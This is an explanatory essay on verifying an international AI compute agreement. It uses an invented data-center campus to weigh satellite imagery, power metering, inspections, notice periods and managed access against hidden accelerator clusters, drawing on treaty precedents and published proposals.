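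The leak began with confusing labels. The draft carried the IAEA's label, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", which has no legal force in the United States. The State Department called the contents "Sensitive but Unclassified". Officials in the House of Representatives did not recognize that phrase and sent the document to be printed. Ogden (2009), the printing office's inspector general, found in *Publication of House Document 111-37 on U.S. Nuclear Sites* that some pages with additional information, such as site maps, lacked even the IAEA's label.

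The office recalled its printed copies, but GAO could still find the document on several websites that October. Congress had exempted the information from freedom-of-information requests, but the exemption made no difference because people could get the document without requesting it.

US officials told GAO that the leak did not appear to have damaged national security, but their agencies had not assessed its effects. They relied instead on their earlier review, which had removed information of direct national security significance. Most of the remaining facts were already public, but officials considered them sensitive when compiled in one document. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO* questions this view of compiled information and finds it surprising that GAO recommended stricter secrecy after a leak that did no harm.

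The argument about combining public facts is stronger for Eastfield. Someone could find the cooling yard on a satellite image and the gas plant in a permit, but would have more trouble learning which tenant used which hall and how the halls were connected.

### Dividing the information

Governments have exchanged sensitive site maps before. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams. An AI agreement could keep the whole declaration secret in the same way, or divide it into levels, as in this invented example:

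| Who can see it | Information about Eastfield |
|---|---|
| The public | Location, operator, number of halls and total power |
| Authorized staff of the inspectorate | Site map and the full table, with code names for tenants |
| Inspectors during a visit | Floor plans, cable and pipe routes, guard posts, and tenants' names and contracts |

Keeping the most sensitive documents on site has a European precedent. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 15 December 2005* (2005) describes a practice in which particularly sensitive design information stays at the nuclear installation under a safeguards seal. Inspectors can consult the documents there, and a broken seal would show that someone might have changed them.

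Code names would hide Eastfield's tenants from most readers, but each company would need the same code at every campus. Otherwise, the inspectorate could not tell that tenant A also rented a building next to another campus, and might not count its accelerators at both sites together.

Keeping information on site also makes it less useful for deciding where to inspect. Inspectors could wait until they arrived to see the warehouse's floor plan. But if the building's 5 MW power supply appeared only in the sealed documents, they might never think to visit.

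## How inspectors would use a campus description

Inspectors could first compare Eastfield's declaration with outside evidence, then choose which buildings to enter, check each building against its entry, and follow up on anything that did not match.

The warehouse, W-1, makes a good test case. Ruritania has declared parts, 144 spare accelerators and a test stand for five racks there. Suppose the operator has also installed 1,700 undeclared accelerators in a back room. They would fill about 24 racks and use nearly all of the building's 5 MW supply. (If the campus's cooling yard removed their heat, more of the 5 MW could go to computing, and the total could approach 2,400.)

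The hidden racks would be equivalent to about 4,250 H100s. That is more than 250 times the limit of 16 in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and about four times the size at which Aguirre's proposed oversight would begin. It is less than half the size at which Miotti and colleagues would ban a cluster outright, which is roughly 10,000 H100s. At half speed, the racks could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, in about 65 hours.

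### At the desk

An analyst would first compare the site map with a recent satellite image. The yards should contain what Ruritania declared, including ten gas turbines and enough equipment for 440 MW of cooling. If all the cooling units were chillers like those at Colossus 2, there would be about 270.

The analyst would then check the declaration against documents. The gas plant's air permit should cover turbines with a total output of 200 MW, and the grid company's records should show a 400 MW connection. Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data more readily than other kinds of intelligence. However, the documents would come from Ruritania's own agencies and companies, so they could match the declaration even if it were false. Satellite images are better evidence because Ruritania does not control them.

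These checks would probably miss the hidden racks. The warehouse is on the map, and the declared total already includes its 5 MW. That is about 1% of the 508 MW the campus can use, so ordinary changes in the halls' workload would easily mask it.

Cooling offers a better chance of detection. The racks would produce about 3.6 MW of heat, but the warehouse has only 1 MW of cooling. The operator would need either two more chillers, which an analyst might notice, or a buried pipe to the cooling yard, which has 40 MW of spare capacity. The pipe would be invisible once the ground had recovered.

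Infrared images might also help. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, while an ordinary warehouse normally cools at night. But the declared test stand can produce 700 kW of heat, so the operator would have an innocent explanation for a warm roof.

Scher and colleagues have rated how useful different methods would be for one state to check another's clusters. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s, they rate satellite images and power monitoring as very useful. For 1,000, they still rate inspections as very useful, but they rate satellite images as only somewhat useful and do not count power monitoring as useful. The hidden cluster falls between these sizes, and it would be harder to detect than a similar cluster standing alone because the neighboring halls use so much more power.

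### Choosing the buildings

If inspectors had time to enter three of Eastfield's ten declared structures and picked them at random, they would have a 30% chance of including the warehouse. If they used the declaration to choose, the warehouse's unexplained power supply should put it near the top of their list.

Inspectors would also have reason to visit the network building. Its 2 MW supply could run about 680 accelerators, equivalent to 1,700 H100s, if its switches used little of the power. Unlike the warehouse, it already has enough cooling for them. The office could run about 340 accelerators, equivalent to 850 H100s, which is below the fictional agreement's trigger of 1,000 but far above the draft treaty's. Inspectors might also want to see H-4, the hall that technicians are still fitting out, because a few extra racks would not look out of place there.

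Inspectors should choose at least one building at random. If they always went to the building with the most unexplained power, an operator could put the racks in another building. The operator could also understate a warehouse's power supply, but that would be risky because an inspector could compare the declared figure with the transformer's rating plate.

### Inside the warehouse

Once inside, inspectors could make four checks:

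- **Measure the rooms.** The hidden racks, with aisles and electrical equipment, might need 100 m², less than 1% of the warehouse's floor area. If the rooms did not add up to the building's outside dimensions, inspectors could ask what was behind the wall.
- **Follow the power.** They could trace each circuit from the transformer and measure its current. The declared equipment should use less than 1 MW.
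- **Follow the pipes and cables.** A cooling pipe to C-1 would contradict the declaration. A thick bundle of network cables would be hard to explain in a storage area.
- **Count the accelerators.** Inspectors could compare the 144 spares with the chip register. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample of the expected chips, but warn that a determined adversary could get around basic serial numbers.

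The operator might instead keep the 1,700 accelerators switched off in crates. Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 crates and the accelerators fill 108 of them. Inspectors who opened 20 crates at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one accelerator.

The table compares the checks in three versions of the test. The results are judgments based on the invented campus.

| Check | Racks running, with two new chillers | Racks running, with a pipe to the cooling yard | Accelerators switched off, in crates |
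|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Might notice | Would miss | Would miss |
| Electricity use of the whole campus | Would miss | Would miss | Would miss |
| Meter on the warehouse's supply | Would notice | Would notice | Would miss |
| Measuring rooms and tracing pipes | Would notice | Would notice | Would miss |
| Opening 20 crates | Would miss | Would miss | Would probably notice |
| Chip register | Would help if the accelerators were ever on it | Would help if the accelerators were ever on it | Would help if the accelerators were ever on it |
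| Interviews with staff | Might notice | Might notice | Might notice |

A permanent meter on the warehouse's supply would be especially valuable because it would keep working after the inspectors left. It would also be much simpler than monitoring each accelerator.

### Resolving a mismatch

Suppose the meter shows the warehouse is using 4.8 MW. Inspectors would ask the operator to explain, and each possible answer would lead to a different check.

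The operator might say that the test stand is busy. Five racks should use only about 700 kW, so inspectors could count the racks there. If the operator said that the extra racks were customers' returns awaiting repair, inspectors could ask for delivery papers and check whether the racks had cables and cooling connected, since racks awaiting repair should not be using several megawatts.

A less suspicious mismatch would be a 5 MW supply with almost nothing connected to it. The operator might be planning a larger test stand, in which case there should be drawings or equipment orders. Inspectors could accept the explanation, seal the unused circuits and check the seals on the next visit. Ruritania would add the plan to the building's entry.

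If the two sides could not agree, the dispute would pass to governments. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. This is fast for diplomacy, but the hidden racks could finish a prohibited training run in about half of those five days. Inspectors would therefore need a way to preserve the situation while they waited, such as cutting power to the disputed racks. The draft could support this, because it says that if the available methods cannot provide enough assurance about AI hardware, the owner must switch it off and inspectors must be able to confirm that it stays off.

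### What researchers have proposed

Several proposals include physical inspections but differ in how much they rely on them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) puts trial audits and inspections of data centers in the last of five phases for building an international AI agency. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

| Source | Proposed check | Estimate of readiness or value |
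|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Counting chips and checking their identities | Under a year, with no major technical obstacle |
| Scher and Thiergart | Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center | Under two years, with no major technical obstacle |
| Baker and colleagues | Design checks for hidden rooms, tamper-evident cameras and visits to suspect sites | Useful only as supplements to stronger methods |
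| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors, cameras and power measurements at declared clusters | Monitoring of clusters above 10,000 H100s from the first day, and of all covered clusters within two years |
| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Physical inspection | Deployable now, but labor-intensive and not continuous |
| Belfield | Trial audits and inspections | The last of five phases |

Some of this disagreement arises because the sources measure different things, and a method can be ready to use but still unreliable. Scher and Thiergart estimate how soon states could carry out a check if they had political will comparable to that behind the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. Baker and colleagues ask whether a state could evade the check, and conclude that it could.

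The design check is the closest to a site declaration. Baker and colleagues borrow it from the IAEA, whose inspectors visit nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes. Inspectors could do the same at a data center before contractors close the walls and bury the pipes. Such visits would have made the secret pipe from Eastfield's warehouse much riskier to build, but they would not help with the many campuses already built.

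Baker and colleagues also argue that a weak check can make a stronger one more effective. A state might build a data center underwater to hide it from satellites, for example, but few companies have experience doing this, and one of their employees might report it. Eastfield's operator would similarly need electricians, pipefitters and technicians to install the hidden racks. Inspectors could interview them separately and compare their answers.

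Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections of sites suspected of housing an undeclared cluster, with up to 20 a year in each country. Their draft requires the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to approve each inspection by consensus. Read literally, this would let either country block an inspection on its own territory.

Inspectors would not need a challenge inspection to enter Eastfield's halls, because the draft requires continuous on-site verification at declared clusters. They might need one for the warehouse, since the draft does not define where a facility ends and a state could argue that inspectors in the halls had no right to enter the building next door.

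### How much notice to give

The right notice period depends on what an operator could hide before inspectors arrive. An operator can stop a training run in minutes at most, and can make encrypted records unreadable just as quickly by destroying the key. No practical notice period is short enough to prevent either, so inspectors would need evidence that the operator could not change, such as readings from a sealed meter.

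Removing hardware takes longer. Each hidden rack has 18 removable trays with four accelerators apiece. If a technician needs ten minutes to take out one tray and put it on a cart, twelve technicians could empty all 24 racks in about six hours. With two hours' notice, they could remove only about a third of the accelerators.

Moving whole racks would be slower because each weighs more than a tonne and contains liquid. If a crew needed three hours per rack, four crews would take 18 hours.

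| Action | Assumed time | Could inspectors still find evidence after two hours' notice? | After 24 hours' notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Minutes | Only in independent records | Only in independent records |
| Erase encrypted records | Minutes | Only in copies held elsewhere | Only in copies held elsewhere |
| Remove the accelerator trays | Six hours | Yes, about two-thirds would remain | Only the empty racks |
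| Remove the racks | 18 hours | Yes | Only the wiring and pipes |
| Remove the heavy wiring and pipes | Several days | Yes | Yes |

Two hours would be a sensible limit when inspectors are already on the campus, as they would be under the draft by Scher and colleagues. It matches the notice that nuclear inspectors give when they are already on a site.

For other places, the draft requires access within 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the site and inspect any people or vehicles that leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such check on the first day. But the officials would have to get there quickly. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, which is already long enough to empty hidden racks.

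The operator could still move the racks within the campus while inspectors watched the gates. H-4 has 90 declared racks, all switched off, and another 24 could stand beside them. Inspectors would have to count the racks in H-4 while searching the warehouse, or prohibit movement between buildings until they had finished both.

### Showing racks without showing models

An inspector can count racks without seeing the model that runs on them. A model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are digital files that nobody can read by looking at a server. The secrets an inspector could see are more ordinary, such as a new chip design, the layout of the network or a customer's name on a door.

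Managed access at Eastfield could work as follows:

- The operator locks every screen and covers tenants' names and unreleased equipment.
- Inspectors leave their phones and computers outside. They bring no device that can connect to a server, and they take no storage devices away.
- Inspectors walk every aisle and count the racks. They choose a few racks at random, and a technician opens them to show how many trays are inside.
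- The operator takes any photographs with a camera that both sides have examined. Both sides review the pictures before inspectors leave.
- Inspectors measure the current on each building's power supply and trace the main cables and pipes. They do not read the data in the network cables.

The operator could keep an especially sensitive rack covered and let inspectors measure its size and power use. Inspectors would be less certain about the type of accelerator inside, but they could assume it was the most powerful model that would fit.

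Power readings need care because they can reveal more than total power use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The researchers worked with cooperative data centers, so the result does not show that the method would catch an operator trying to evade it. But it suggests that a rival could learn something about a company's work from detailed readings. For the warehouse, 15-minute averages would be enough to distinguish 4.8 MW from less than 1 MW, and would reveal much less.

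The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also provides a precedent for inspecting a site from outside. US and Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of former missile factories. They could weigh large vehicles that left and scan some of them, but could not enter the factories. Inspectors at a similar checkpoint could look for accelerators leaving Eastfield, but they would learn little about what was already inside.

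### Objections to checking sites

Uranium leaves particles that inspectors may find years later, as they did in Iran, but accelerators leave no comparable trace. If Eastfield's operator removed the hidden racks a week before a visit, inspectors might find heavy wiring and a capped pipe, but these would not prove that a cluster had been there. An empty room is good evidence only for the day of the visit. Seals, meters and cameras can cover the time between visits, and inspectors can use the chip register to try to trace the 1,700 missing accelerators. But none of these would expose a cluster that used unregistered chips and was removed before monitoring began.

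A second objection is that an operator could train a prohibited model in H-1 even if H-1 matched its entry. This is true, so the proposals combine inspections with checks on the computing itself.

But some limits on computing are physical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing accelerators into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still run models that answer users' questions in text, but could not efficiently share the data needed for a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras to watch them, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take one to two years to develop and introduce. Like the draft treaty's bandwidth limit, this restriction might not work for long, and it could also prevent permitted work with images or video.

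The site map also cannot show who is using the accelerators from another country. Tenant A might rent H-1 to a foreign laboratory without anyone visiting Eastfield. Cloud companies already record customers' computing time and hardware for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers these records usable for monitoring now. The records have gaps because a customer can divide its work among several companies. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly avoids this problem by monitoring what the chips do, wherever the user is.

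Companies may still object that inspectors could steal trade secrets. Belfield replies that inspections would cover only the largest clusters, so few companies would have to accept them. This works for an agreement with a high threshold, but not for one that starts at 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they point out that governments already station inspectors in private businesses. For example, each US commercial nuclear power plant has two resident inspectors. But those inspectors work for the plant's own government, and a company might reasonably worry more about inspectors from a rival country.

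Governments also have secrets to protect, so the draft would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring at sensitive places, such as military data centers. Scher and colleagues recognize that other countries might consider this unfair. The reduced access would also give a state that wanted to cheat a good reason to hide racks on a military base instead of in Eastfield's warehouse.
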